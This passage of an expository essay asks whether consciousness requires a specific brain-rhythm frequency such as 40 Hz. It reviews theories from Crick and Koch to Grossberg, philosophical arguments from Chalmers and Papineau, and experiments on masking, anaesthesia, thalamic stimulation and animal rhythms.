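The best-known frequency is 40 Hz, from Crick and Koch's *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990). Crick and Koch concentrated on visual awareness, which they considered the most promising form of consciousness to study. On their account, the brain first selects a conspicuous location in the scene. Attention then acts on the visual areas that register colour, shape and motion at that location and makes the relevant neurons fire in synchrony, which gives them more influence on other cells.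 Crick and Koch suggested that these neurons' oscillations then activate working memory, which holds the object in mind for a few seconds, but they admitted that this step had no experimental support.

The 40 Hz figure came from recordings, mostly in lightly anaesthetised cats. In one experiment, two neurons 7 millimetres apart in the visual cortex oscillated at about 50 Hz, and their activity was more strongly correlated when a single bar moved across the scene than when two shorter bars did. Crick and Koch used "40 Hz" as a label for frequencies between 35 and 75 Hz. Their theory mainly required correlated firing. Oscillation seemed the easiest way to achieve it, and cells that already tended to oscillate near 40 Hz would quickly join the oscillation. They also tentatively proposed a second, more fleeting kind of awareness, whose features are bound in advance by the brain's wiring or by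 long practice. This kind would presumably not need the oscillation.

Crick and Koch (2003) no longer thought that synchronised firing, at 40 Hz or otherwise, was sufficient for the neural correlate of consciousness, which they defined as the smallest set of neural events that produces a particular feature of what someone perceives. They now proposed that coalitions of neurons compete, and that the winning coalition embodies what a person is conscious of. They thought synchrony probably helps a new coalition to compete. A single bar on an empty background may face no real competition, so the cortex might not synchronise in response to it. A coalition that has already won may also persist without synchrony for a while. On this account, synchrony helps percepts become conscious, but some can do so without it. This fits the finding by Revonsuo's group that activity near 40 Hz increased while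 a percept was forming.

Koch has since become more sceptical about frequency in particular. In *Are the Brain's Electromagnetic Fields the Seat of Consciousness?* (Nautilus, 2020), he describes himself as "less enthused" about assigning functions to frequency bands, "let alone experience". He puts the timescale relevant to consciousness at 5 to 500 milliseconds. Rhythms with cycles of those lengths have frequencies of 2 to 200 Hz, a range that includes every band from delta to gamma.

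### Waking, dreaming and large-scale synchrony

Rodolfo Llinás, a neuroscientist at New York University, based a different 40 Hz theory on loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a deep brain structure that relays most sensory signals. Llinás and Ribary (1993), in *Coherent 40-Hz oscillation characterizes dream state in humans*, recorded the magnetic fields around the heads of five adults. They found strong, coherent 40 Hz activity in waking and in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, but very little in deep sleep. Sounds reset the rhythm during waking but not during REM sleep.

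Llinás and Ribary proposed that loops through parts of the thalamus devoted to particular senses supply the content of experience, while a loop through less specialised parts binds that content together in time. Both kinds of loop resonate at 40 Hz. The rhythm persists in dreams, when sounds no longer reset it, so its tempo must come from the cells and loops rather than from the outside world. Activity also swept from the front of the head to the back with a delay of up to 12 or 13 milliseconds, about half a cycle. Llinás and Ribary called the rhythm a correlate of cognition, which leaves open the possibility that loops with another natural rate could serve the same function.

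Wolf Singer, whose group helped to discover synchronised oscillations in cat visual cortex, later developed a theory of consciousness with the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni. According to Closer To Truth's *Singer and Melloni’s Large-Scale Synchrony*, a summary that Melloni verified in 2025, they hold that conscious perception emerges only when distant, specialised brain regions synchronise, while unconscious processing, even of meaning, stays local. They say this synchrony typically occurs in the gamma band, with slower theta rhythms often setting the pace. In their account, gamma accompanies the updating of conscious contents, and theta helps to maintain them.

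They also suggest that the sense of presence may simply be what it feels like for large-scale neural systems to synchronise. This is close to the constituent claim, but it doesn't name a frequency. The division of labour between gamma and theta requires a faster rhythm to update the contents and a slower one to hold them. Rhythms at 400 and 60 MHz could divide the work the same way as rhythms at 40 and 6 Hz.

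### Much faster and much slower rhythms

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff look for consciousness inside the neuron, in protein tubes called microtubules. In their theory, orchestrated objective reduction, parts of these tubes enter quantum superpositions, in which two arrangements of matter exist at once. Each superposition collapses after a time

τ ≈ ħ/*E*_G,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *E*_G is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements. If the superposition is suitably organised, its collapse is a moment of experience.

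Penrose and Hameroff at first took τ to be about 25 milliseconds, to match the 40 Hz rhythm. *Consciousness in the universe* (2014) focuses instead on microtubule vibrations at megahertz frequencies and above, and suggests that the slower rhythms measured on the scalp might be beats. When two vibrations differ slightly in frequency, they drift in and out of step at a rate equal to the difference, so vibrations at 10 MHz and 10.00004 MHz would beat at 40 Hz. By the formula, a collapse after 100 nanoseconds needs an *E*_G 250,000 times larger than a collapse after 25 milliseconds.

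Most of the criticism concerns whether such superpositions could survive in a warm brain. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that those in microtubules would last only about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hameroff and two colleagues replied with an estimate of 10 to 100 microseconds, which is still far too short for the original 25 milliseconds but long enough for a 100-nanosecond superposition.

*The fMRI signal, slow cortical potential and consciousness* (He and Raichle, 2009) proposes that consciousness arises from much slower activity called slow cortical potentials, which are shifts in voltage below about 4 Hz. Because these potentials come largely from long-lasting inputs to the outer layers of the cortex, where many long-range connections end, they are good candidates for integrating information over wide areas. Signal delays also disrupt slow rhythms less, since a 20-millisecond delay is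 four fifths of a cycle at 40 Hz but only a fiftieth of a cycle at 1 Hz.

In 2017, the psychiatrist and philosopher Georg Northoff and his co-author Zirui Huang set out a temporo-spatial theory of consciousness that includes fluctuations as slow as 0.01 Hz. A cycle at that rate lasts 100 seconds, whereas Crick and Koch estimated in 1990 that people become conscious of simple things within 50 to 250 milliseconds. Such a slow rhythm can't supply a new cycle for each percept, so it would have to act as a background condition for faster events. Northoff accordingly emphasises how fast rhythms nest within slow ones and how the brain aligns its timing with that of the body and the environment. These are relations between timescales, and a theory built on them doesn't obviously need any single frequency.

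Stephen Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory makes resonance essential without fixing a rate. "Resonance" here means that two levels of processing reinforce each other. A lower level sends up a pattern of features, and a higher level sends back the pattern it has learned to expect. In a simple version, the two levels resonate if

(number of matching features) ÷ (number of features in the input) ≥ ρ,

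where ρ, the vigilance, sets how good the match must be. If eight of ten features match, the levels resonate at a vigilance of 0.7. At 0.9 they do not, and the network searches for another category. Both sides of the inequality are pure numbers, so speeding up the network leaves the condition unchanged.

Crick and Koch remarked in 2003 that Grossberg's theory made little reference to consciousness, though he had argued in 1999 that all conscious states are resonant states. In a later model by Grossberg and Massimiliano Versace, patterns that match well produce gamma oscillations, and mismatches produce slower beta oscillations. The frequency therefore results from how well the patterns match, given the properties of the simulated cells.

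| Theory | Rate | Length of one cycle | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch, 1990 | 35–75 Hz | 13–29 ms | Binds attended features and activates working memory |
| Llinás and Ribary | About 40 Hz | 25 ms | Joins the contents of experience in time |
| Singer and Melloni | Gamma and theta | 10–33 ms and 125–250 ms | Updates contents and maintains them |
| Penrose and Hameroff | Megahertz and above, with slower beats | 1 µs or less | Times the collapses that constitute experience |
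| He and Raichle | Below about 4 Hz | Over 250 ms | Integrates information across the cortex |
| Northoff | From about 0.01 Hz upwards | Up to 100 s | Provides slow cycles in which faster ones nest |
| Grossberg | None fixed | None fixed | Reinforces patterns that match expectation |

These proposals can't all be right about the one frequency that consciousness requires. They are easier to reconcile if each describes a different part of the same brain's activity.

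### How cortex makes gamma

Gamma rhythms arise as inhibitory neurons repeatedly silence the excitatory neurons that drive them, and the several milliseconds that inhibition takes to fade largely set the length of the cycle. A simplified formula for that length is

*T* = *d* + τ ln(*g*₀/*g*₁),

where *d* is the delay before inhibition takes hold, τ is the time constant with which it decays, *g*₀ is its initial strength and *g*₁ is the strength at which the excitatory cells overcome it. Suppose *d* is 2 milliseconds, τ is 10 milliseconds and inhibition must fall to a tenth of its initial strength. The cycle then lasts about 25 milliseconds, which gives 40 Hz. If a stronger input let the cells fire when inhibition had fallen to only a fifth, the rhythm would speed up to about 55 Hz. Doubling the decay time instead would slow it to about 21 Hz.

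The decay time depends on the receptors that respond to GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter in the brain. Experimenters have slowed gamma rhythms in slices of brain tissue with barbiturates, which prolong the inhibition. *The gamma rhythm as a guardian of brain health* describes experiments in living animals that also support the involvement of inhibitory cells. When researchers used light to stimulate fast-spiking inhibitory cells rhythmically, gamma increased selectively at the stimulation frequency. The reviewers add that inhibitory cells can generate the rhythm among themselves if they get enough excitation. They also report that some cells' membranes respond best at certain frequencies, which helps keep the rhythm steady when the input fluctuates.

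In this sense, 40 Hz is a by-product of the chemistry. If the delay and the decay time were both ten million times shorter, the same circuit would oscillate at 400 MHz. Evolution may still have favoured receptors with this decay time because the resulting rhythm was useful. The *guardian* review notes that a gamma cycle is about as long as the time constants of neuronal membranes and the time windows for changes in synapses. It also cites reports of gamma in flies, locusts and birds. The rhythm may do something important in very different brains, or the frequencies may be similar because these animals also use GABA for fast inhibition and have neurons with broadly similar membranes.

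Different mechanisms can also produce gamma rhythms. In macaques, the visual cortex can generate gamma without gamma input from the thalamus, whereas in mice the retina and thalamus contribute. One region of the hippocampus receives rhythms of 30–50 Hz from one source and 60–100 Hz from another, and generates its own at 100–150 Hz. A theorist who says that consciousness requires gamma has to say which of these rhythms count, and whether a rhythm of the same frequency from another mechanism would also count.

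### The argument for a required frequency

Few theorists spell out the reasoning that would lead from these observations to the frequency view. It could run as follows:

1. Human consciousness goes with rhythm R.
2. The frequency of R explains something about consciousness that no other frequency could explain.
3. Therefore consciousness requires that frequency.

Even the correlation in the first premise is hard to interpret. In *Theories of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Papineau describes how researchers test theories such as Crick and Koch's by checking whether the states a theory counts as conscious match the states people are aware of in themselves. This test could pick out the states people can introspect rather than all the states that feel like something. Mice and cats, for example, may have feelings without being able to think about them. A rhythm that tracked human reports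 perfectly might therefore be a correlate of introspection rather than of feeling in general.

Even if the correlation is sound, the conclusion follows only if "no other frequency" covers every possible system. If human cortex could bind features only at 40 Hz, that would not show that a chip needs the same rate to bind them. Human brains also operate at about 37 °C, but hardly anyone infers that consciousness requires that temperature.

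One way to test the second premise is to list the other durations involved in what the frequency is supposed to explain, and ask whether the explanation would still hold if the oscillation's cycle and all those durations changed by the same factor. The advantage that Engel and colleagues saw in gamma for linking distant areas would remain, because it depends on the ratio of signal travel time to cycle length. The match between gamma cycles and membrane time constants, the resonance that Llinás described, and the tolerance of slow potentials for delay also depend on ratios, so they would remain too.

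Crick and Koch suggested that only a few distinct oscillations can coexist, which might be why people can attend to only a few things at once. This explanation looks more directly connected to experience, but the number of oscillations that fit depends on the width of the available frequency band relative to the spacing they need. A band ten times as wide, with ten times the spacing, would hold the same number.

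Penrose and Hameroff's theory is the exception, because it relies on ħ, a constant of nature that would be the same in a faster copy. Making every collapse happen a million times sooner would require a million times as much gravitational energy, so the copy would have to differ in its arrangement of mass as well as its speed. But Penrose and Hameroff still have no reason to insist on one frequency, since their formula allows any collapse time given the right energy, and they themselves moved from milliseconds to much shorter times.

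A defender of the frequency view needs something that ties consciousness to a particular frequency in hertz and does not speed up with the rest of the system. An environment that changes at its own pace could do this, but relying on it leads to the relative-speed view. Relying on a minimum duration for any experience would lead to the window view. The remaining option is to drop the second premise and claim that consciousness is oscillation in a certain frequency range, as water is H₂O.

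### Why any frequency should feel like something

David Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, used Crick and Koch's theory to illustrate a general complaint. He allowed that oscillations might explain how the brain binds information and stores it in working memory, but this leaves open why binding and storage come with any experience. The theory links oscillations to consciousness by assuming that binding and experience go together, so it cannot explain why they do.

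Crick and Koch had deliberately put that question aside. In their 2003 paper they wrote that no one had produced a plausible explanation of how the experience of redness could arise from the actions of the brain, and they hoped that finding the neural correlates would make the problem clearer. Replying to a commentary by Kurthen, Engel and colleagues conceded that researchers should perhaps speak of neural correlates of conscious *behaviour*, since experiments measure behaviour, including what people report.

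Chalmers's complaint undermines the second premise if the "something" that frequency explains is the existence of experience. But it does not support the structure-only view, because a pattern of phase differences, like a rate of 40 Hz or a minimum duration, leaves open why experience exists.

Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, rejects the demand to explain why a brain process feels the way it does. Once someone knows that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, it makes no sense to ask why the two were the same man. Likewise, if an experience is identical to a brain process, there is no further fact about why the process feels that way. He argues that people keep asking because they can't help thinking of the feeling and the process as two things. A defender of the frequency view could similarly say that being conscious just is having neurons locked at 40 Hz, and refuse to explain why.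 But we would then need evidence that consciousness is identical to locking at 40 Hz rather than to something else, such as the same pattern of locking at any speed.

*Neural Synchrony and the Causal Efficacy of Consciousness* (2018) favours something like the more general identity. It presents synchrony as a temporal pattern that different physical systems can share, much as a water molecule and a plastic model of it share a bond angle of 104.5 degrees. If phenomenal properties partly consist in such patterns, artificial systems and creatures very unlike humans could have them. The analogy gives the structure-only view some support, since the model has the same shape as the molecule despite being millions of times larger. But the angle makes the molecule electrically polar only in combination with the charges on its atoms, and the plastic model is not polar. A defender of the frequency view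 could say that a phase pattern also needs the right physical basis to produce experience, though that would not show that the basis includes a particular speed.

### Whether "consciousness" picks out a frequency at all

Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, gives a reason to doubt that research on people could ever settle such a choice. If some physical property P is present whenever people report pain and absent whenever they deny it, then a more abstract structural property S, which P realises in humans, will fit the reports equally well. Papineau then imagines a silicon double of a human, with S but not P. If someone pricked it with a pin, it would say it was in pain whether pain is P or S, because its structure determines what it says, so its testimony can't settle which of the two pain is.

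Papineau's example concerns chemistry, but the same problem arises for frequency. Let P be a pattern of phase locking between 30 and 100 Hz, and let S be the same pattern at any speed. If human consciousness always comes with P, it always comes with S too. A copy of a brain that was uniformly sped up, in a simulated world sped up by the same factor, would have S without P. Its reports of its experiences, slowed to normal speed, would match the original's whether consciousness was P or S.

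Papineau thinks there may be no fact about whether the copy is conscious, rather than a fact nobody can discover, because the concept of consciousness is vague. People form the concept from human examples, and nothing in those examples fixes whether it refers to P or S. He compares it to an old Arctic word for whale oil, whose speakers later encountered a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. Their earlier usage need not have determined whether the word covered the new substance. On this account, the copy definitely feels however it feels, but it is indeterminate whether its state is similar enough to human experience to count as "conscious". The frequency view and the structure-only view would then be two ways of making a vague word more precise.

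Many people will object that there is either something it is like to be the copy or there isn't. Papineau doubts that the phrase "like something to be" draws a sharp line between the many ways things can exist, from cats and slugs to plants and stones. His position also depends on materialism. If experience is something more than the physical, as Chalmers believes, there could be a definite answer about the copy however vague the physical concepts are. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) concludes that the version of the argument in Papineau's book *Thinking About Consciousness* fails to establish the vagueness he claims.

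Even if Papineau is right, experiments can rule out some of the narrower candidates. He accepts that a property can't be what consciousness is if people report being conscious without it. If someone were clearly conscious while their cortex produced no synchrony between 35 and 75 Hz, then human consciousness would not require that range, whatever we decided to say about the faster copy.

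## Experiments on frequency and consciousness

Most experiments on rhythms and consciousness compare a conscious condition with an unconscious one, such as words that people see with words they miss, or waking with anaesthesia. If locking at 40 Hz appears only in the conscious condition, the locking might matter, or the frequency, or both. An experiment to separate these possibilities would have to change the frequency while keeping the pattern of locking the same. The closest experiments so far have stimulated the thalamus of anaesthetised monkeys at different rates to rouse them.

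### Seen and unseen words

People can read a word shown for about 30 milliseconds, but usually not if another pattern, called a mask, appears straight after it. In *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception* (2007), Melloni, Singer and colleagues showed people masked words while recording the electroencephalogram (EEG), which measures voltages at the scalp. Seen and unseen words strengthened local gamma activity by similar amounts, but only seen words also produced a short burst of gamma locking between distant regions, within about 200 milliseconds.

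Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, made a similar comparison with electrodes inside the brains of ten people with epilepsy. Each word appeared for 29 milliseconds, with or without a mask after it. The patients did no better than chance at judging whether a masked word was emotionally positive or negative. Visible words increased locking in the beta band (13–30 Hz) between 300 and 500 milliseconds after they appeared. Masked words produced no significant change across the 1,283 pairs of electrodes. High gamma (50–100 Hz) became much stronger after visible words, but locking in that band did not increase.

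In both studies, seeing a word went with long-distance locking, but at different frequencies. The difference may come partly from the methods. Tiny eye movements can produce gamma signals at the scalp that look like brain activity, and electrodes inside the brain largely avoid this problem. But Gaillard and colleagues could only use sites that the patients' doctors had chosen, and few patients had both frontal and posterior electrodes. Taken at face value, their result still counts against the view that becoming conscious of a word requires long-distance locking in the gamma band.

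Gaillard and colleagues cite an explanation for the beta band based on how long signals take to travel between brain areas. Distant areas have trouble synchronising when this travel time is long compared with one cycle. If it varies by 5 milliseconds, a 75 Hz rhythm arrives up to three eighths of a cycle off, while a 20 Hz rhythm is off by at most a tenth. In a copy of the brain running ten million times faster, with delays shortened in proportion, the same reasoning would favour 200 MHz over 750 MHz. The group's earlier computer models had linked conscious access to gamma, and one of them specifically to 40–45 Hz. But Gaillard and colleagues note that those frequencies resulted from the travel times they had put into the models, and that nobody knows the human values in detail.

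Masked words also slightly increased beta locking within the visual areas between 200 and 300 milliseconds, although this result would not survive a strict correction for the number of tests. If the effect is real, beta locking occurred locally without awareness but extended over long distances only with awareness.

Masking a word also degrades the signal reaching the visual cortex, which weakens comparisons between masked and visible words. Aru, Axmacher and colleagues avoided this problem in *Local Category-Specific Gamma Band Responses in the Visual Cortex Do Not Reflect Conscious Perception* (2012). They showed degraded pictures to people with epilepsy and recorded from inside the visual cortex. Some pictures were easier to recognise because they contained more visual information, and others because the patients had already seen a clear version. Both made people more likely to perceive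 what was in the picture, but only the extra visual information increased the local gamma response. Gamma in those areas apparently depended on the visual input rather than on what the person perceived. However, the study measured the strength of local gamma, so it leaves open whether long-distance locking follows perception.

Other results also depend on what researchers measure and where. *Dynamic large-scale network synchronization from perception to action* reports that gamma locking fell below its resting level when people failed to detect a stimulus, which supports a link between gamma locking and awareness. However, *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* describes stronger beta and gamma activity over the left side of the forehead just before targets that people then missed. A theory that requires gamma would have to specify which areas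 must produce it and when.

### Rivalry and the theta rhythm

Binocular rivalry needs no mask, because the percept switches while both pictures stay in view. Doesburg, Green and colleagues (2009), in *Rhythms of Consciousness*, recorded EEG from nine people who pressed a button whenever their percept changed. Activity at 35–45 Hz rose about 570 milliseconds before the press, fell, and rose again about 250 milliseconds before it. During both bursts, areas at the front of the brain synchronised with an area in the parietal cortex, towards the back. Only the later burst included a region of the right temporal lobe that helps to recognise complex patterns, and the part of the motor cortex that controls the responding hand.

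Doesburg and colleagues propose that each burst assembles one moment of experience and that a theta rhythm sets when the next can begin. They estimate that the bursts recur at roughly 4–6 Hz, although the two bursts they analysed are about 320 milliseconds apart, which by itself would suggest 3 Hz. In four of the regions, gamma strength varied with the phase of the local theta rhythm. Percepts lasted 782 milliseconds on average, so most theta cycles cannot have brought a new one. On their account, each cycle allows the percept to change, and some other process determines whether it does.

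The experiment gives gamma and theta different roles, but it wasn't designed to show that those roles depend on those frequencies. Doesburg and colleagues chose the 35–45 Hz range for their main analysis because earlier work had linked it to perception. Their evidence for theta is also weaker than for gamma. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness*, a review of the field, gives theta and delta no section of their own because its authors knew of little evidence that either contributes to conscious vision as such.

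In rivalry experiments, researchers can vary the frequency by making the pictures flicker. If each eye's picture flickers at its own rate, the brain's response to each picture can be identified by that rate. Doesburg and colleagues describe experiments in which distant areas locked more strongly at a picture's flicker rate while the person perceived it, and less once it disappeared from awareness. Srinivasan and colleagues (1999) used flicker of around 7 to 12 Hz, far below gamma. Locking can therefore follow perception at a frequency the experimenter chooses. This doesn't show that the brain could do without gamma, because its own rhythms continue alongside those imposed by the flicker.

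### Gamma without consciousness

If gamma activity were sufficient for consciousness, it should disappear when consciousness does. It does weaken under propofol, the most widely used anaesthetic (Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues, 2021). But Imas and colleagues (2005) found that volatile anaesthetics strengthened the gamma oscillations that flashes of light induced in rats' visual cortex. Most of the cats in which researchers first saw 40 Hz synchrony were also lightly anaesthetised. Akeju and colleagues (2016) saw bursts of gamma at about 27–40 Hz alternating with slow waves in patients who had stopped responding after being given ketamine.

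The evidence from ketamine is weaker than it seems, because a patient who does not respond may still be conscious. People who have had ketamine often describe vivid, dreamlike experiences afterwards. The rats and cats could not report whether they had experienced anything.

Llinás and Ribary found very little coherent 40 Hz activity in deep sleep when they recorded magnetic fields outside the head. Le Van Quyen and colleagues (2010) used fine electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy and found that gamma at 40–120 Hz kept reappearing in deep sleep for several hundred milliseconds at a time, often in many areas at once. However, individual neurons fired together with millisecond precision only if they were in the same area, so the brain had widespread gamma without precise long-distance synchrony. This result is compatible with the view that consciousness requires such synchrony,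 but a theorist who thinks gamma activity is enough would have to say that deep sleepers are briefly conscious every time it returns. Some people do report dreams when researchers wake them from deep sleep.

Evidence from seizures counts against the idea that more synchrony always means more consciousness. Arthuis and colleagues (2009) recorded from 12 people with temporal lobe epilepsy and found that those who lost consciousness during a seizure had more synchrony between distant regions, including the thalamus and parietal cortex. The loss of consciousness was more severe when synchrony was higher. They suggest that excessive synchrony overloads the structures involved and stops them from processing new information. Their measure did not single out gamma, so the result is little evidence about whether frequency matters.

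The propofol experiments support the same point in more detail. Bastos and colleagues recorded from four macaques as the animals lost and regained consciousness. Neurons fired six to eight times a second when the animals were awake, but less than once a second early in the anaesthesia. Their spikes clustered in brief periods, roughly one per second, with very few in between. All the recorded areas of cortex became more strongly locked to one another, and to the thalamus, at around 1 Hz. Two frontal areas also became more strongly locked to each other at 7–15 Hz.

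Locking at 1 Hz accompanied unconsciousness and faster activity accompanied waking, which fits both the frequency view and the structure-only view. The structure-only view also allows the two states to differ in consciousness, because propofol mainly strengthens inhibition and so changed the relations between the brain's processes as well as their frequencies. If it had instead slowed every process equally, taking a 40 Hz rhythm down to 1 Hz would have stretched a 5-millisecond delay to 200 milliseconds, and nothing suggests that propofol slows nerve fibres that much.

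The monkeys opened their eyes about eight minutes after the infusion ended. The slow rhythm had returned to its waking strength by then, but gamma in the frontal and temporal areas was still weaker than normal ten minutes later. Waking up evidently doesn't require full-strength gamma. This doesn't show whether the monkeys could have woken without any gamma, since it had only weakened.

### A test of two rival theories

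The Cogitate Consortium ran one of the largest experiments on consciousness so far, and one of the main predictions it tested concerned gamma synchrony. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, and its supporters expect to find this network mainly towards the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on which results would count against each theory, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

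The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The remaining 34 were people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains. According to integrated information theory, gamma locking between early visual cortex and areas that respond to faces or objects should have lasted as long as the picture stayed on screen.

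Ferrante and colleagues found no such gamma locking. Locking increased only at 2–25 Hz, for less than 0.75 seconds. Most of this increase came from both areas responding when the picture appeared, which can make two areas look locked even if neither influences the other. The workspace theory had predicted brief gamma or beta locking between the face or object areas and the prefrontal cortex, but they did not find this in the main analysis either.

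The evidence against gamma locking is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in early visual cortex, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The data from the implanted electrodes were between 1.15 and 4.9 times as likely without gamma locking as with it, where a ratio of 1 would favour neither. The consortium also looked for shared changes in the strength of two signals rather than their phase, and found gamma connections between early visual cortex and the object areas, though only brief ones. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the experiment reveals more about the limits of the measurements than about the theories.

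The prediction also combined a frequency with a place and a duration, so its failure does not show which of them was wrong. Ferrante and colleagues say that synchrony theory does not make this prediction. Singer and Melloni, for example, associate gamma with updating the contents of consciousness, which doesn't require gamma to continue for as long as a picture stays in view. The result is more of a problem for the view that an experience consists in gamma locking between those areas and lasts only as long as the locking does. People saw the pictures for up to one and a half seconds, and nobody found gamma locking that lasted as long.

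*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in monkeys and mice. Researchers can record from individual neurons much more easily in these animals than in people, so more precise recordings may follow.

### Waking monkeys at different frequencies

Apart from those that used flicker, the studies so far observed rhythms without controlling them. Stimulation can show whether a change in the brain causes a change in consciousness. In *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020) anaesthetised two macaques with isoflurane or propofol. They then electrically stimulated the central lateral nucleus, a part of the thalamus with wide connections to the frontal and parietal cortex. They scored arousal from 0 to 10,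 based on movements of the limbs, face, body and eyes, and on breathing and heart rate. In the most effective trials at 50 Hz, the score averaged 4.7. The monkeys opened their eyes, blinked and reached with their arms while the anaesthetic was still flowing.

At sites where stimulation worked, the researchers also tried 2, 10 and 200 Hz, but only 50 Hz reliably increased arousal. The number of pulses can't explain this, because the pulses were all alike and stimulation at 200 Hz delivered four times as many per minute as at 50 Hz. Redinbaugh and colleagues point out that some neurons in this nucleus fire 40 to 50 times a second when a monkey is awake. Stimulating at 50 Hz may have worked because it imitated this firing.

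The way the researchers chose their sites weakens this evidence for a special frequency. They always began at 50 Hz. If nothing happened, they moved the electrode by half a millimetre or a millimetre and tried 50 Hz again. They tested other frequencies only after 50 Hz had worked, so a site that responded to 200 Hz but not to 50 Hz would have counted as ineffective. The comparison between frequencies also rests on only 44 observations in two animals.

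Bastos and colleagues roused two of their macaques from propofol anesthesia with electrical pulses at 180 Hz, close to the 200 Hz that had failed to rouse monkeys reliably in the earlier experiment. They based their settings on a treatment that made a minimally conscious patient more responsive. They tested two currents. Under the stronger one, the monkeys opened their eyes and again blinked at puffs of air. The weaker one, also at 180 Hz, had much less effect.

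| | Redinbaugh and colleagues | Bastos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys stimulated | 2 | 2 |
| Anaesthetic | Isoflurane or propofol, with ketamine beforehand | Propofol only |
| Target | Central lateral nucleus | A wider area of the central thalamus |
| Electrodes | One array with small contacts | Pairs of larger arrays, at higher currents |
| Frequencies tried | 2, 10, 50 and 200 Hz | 180 Hz |
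| Usual length of stimulation | 60 seconds | 28.5 seconds |
| Result | Only 50 Hz reliably increased arousal | The stronger current increased arousal |

The studies don't directly contradict each other because their protocols differ in so many ways. A large electrode with a strong current reaches more cells and fibres than a small one, and the best rate may depend on which of them it reaches. Still, together the two results make it hard to argue that 50 Hz is the only rate that can restore consciousness. Redinbaugh and colleagues themselves cite work in people, monkeys and rodents in which stimulation at 100–200 Hz increased arousal. The review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* gives an effective range of 40–100 Hz. Tasserie and colleagues roused anaesthetised macaques at about 130 Hz, and *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*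 adds that this also restored the brain's responses to irregularities in sequences of sounds. Effective rates therefore range from about 40 to 200 Hz.

The effects of stimulation clearly depend on its rate, even if no single rate is essential. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which researchers used light to activate cells in the central lateral nucleus. High rates increased arousal, while low rates made the animals stop what they were doing. The review also cites an experiment on an awake primate in which stimulating this nucleus produced episodes resembling absence seizures, more often at some frequencies than at others. Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022) examined such effects in *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*.

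The resulting rhythm can differ in frequency from the stimulation pulses. When Bastos and colleagues stimulated at 180 Hz, activity in the two frontal areas peaked at 13 and 15 Hz. They suggest that the loop between thalamus and cortex naturally resonates at about that rate. They don't think this rhythm woke the monkeys, because it was already stronger than normal while the monkeys were unconscious. In Redinbaugh and colleagues' experiment, effective stimulation at 50 Hz increased locking between the frontal and parietal areas in both the alpha and gamma bands. Neither study shows that a particular cortical rhythm brought consciousness back, because many things changed together, including how often neurons fired.

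The location of stimulation mattered at least as much as its frequency. Stimulating either the frontal or the parietal area alone at 50 Hz did not rouse the monkeys. Tasserie and colleagues got no response when they stimulated a more ventral part of the thalamus, though *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* notes that they didn't repeat the sound test there. If 50 Hz input were enough by itself, its location should not have mattered so much.

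A better test would compare 50 and 180 Hz in the same animals with the same electrodes, at sites chosen without using either rate. If 50 Hz worked better, the result would fit the frequency view, but it would also fit the structure-only view, because the membranes and synapses of the stimulated neurons take a fixed time to respond and recover. A pulse every 20 milliseconds might suit those cells better than one every 5.6 milliseconds. In a brain whose cells were ten times faster, the best rate might be 500 Hz.

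### Other animals

If consciousness required a particular frequency, we might expect animals with very different brains to share it. Fruit flies have a rhythm at 20–30 Hz that seems to be a candidate. Van Swinderen and Greenspan (2003), in *Salience modulates 20–30 Hz brain activity in Drosophila*, recorded brain activity in flies while objects moved around them. The 20–30 Hz response to an object temporarily strengthened when the object was new or when the researchers paired it with heat or a smell. This activity was also related to how the flies turned to track the object.

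In *Oscillations in the central brain of Drosophila are phase locked to attended visual features*, Grabowska and colleagues (2020) found that the 20–30 Hz rhythm locked to the timing of the object a fly was attending to. They could also switch the fly's attention to a different object by activating a reward circuit. So a brain with well under a million neurons had a rhythm that locked selectively, much as synchrony theorists expect. But the experiments measured attention, and whether flies have any experience is an open question. The rhythm is also slower than gamma by most definitions, although it overlaps with the beta band, in which Gaillard and colleagues found locking for visible words.

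In *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing* (2013), Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer point out that brain volume varies several thousandfold between mammals while the main rhythms keep roughly the same frequencies. Without other changes, a larger brain would have longer signal delays, so keeping the rhythms constant probably required evolutionary adaptations. Buzsáki and his colleagues suggest that thicker, faster nerve fibres made it possible.

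The frequency view explains this constancy by saying that consciousness needs these frequencies, so evolution preserved them. Shared chemistry could also explain it, as with the gamma rhythms of flies and birds. A third possibility is that mammals have muscles that work at broadly similar speeds and must respond to events that happen at similar speeds, so a brain with much slower rhythms might react too late. That explanation suits the relative-speed view. Not every rhythm has stayed the same, however. Jacobs argued in 2014 that the theta rhythm of the hippocampus is slower in people than in rodents, at about 3 Hz rather than 8. If people and rodents are both conscious, consciousness doesn't depend on a fixed rate for that rhythm.

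### What cooling does

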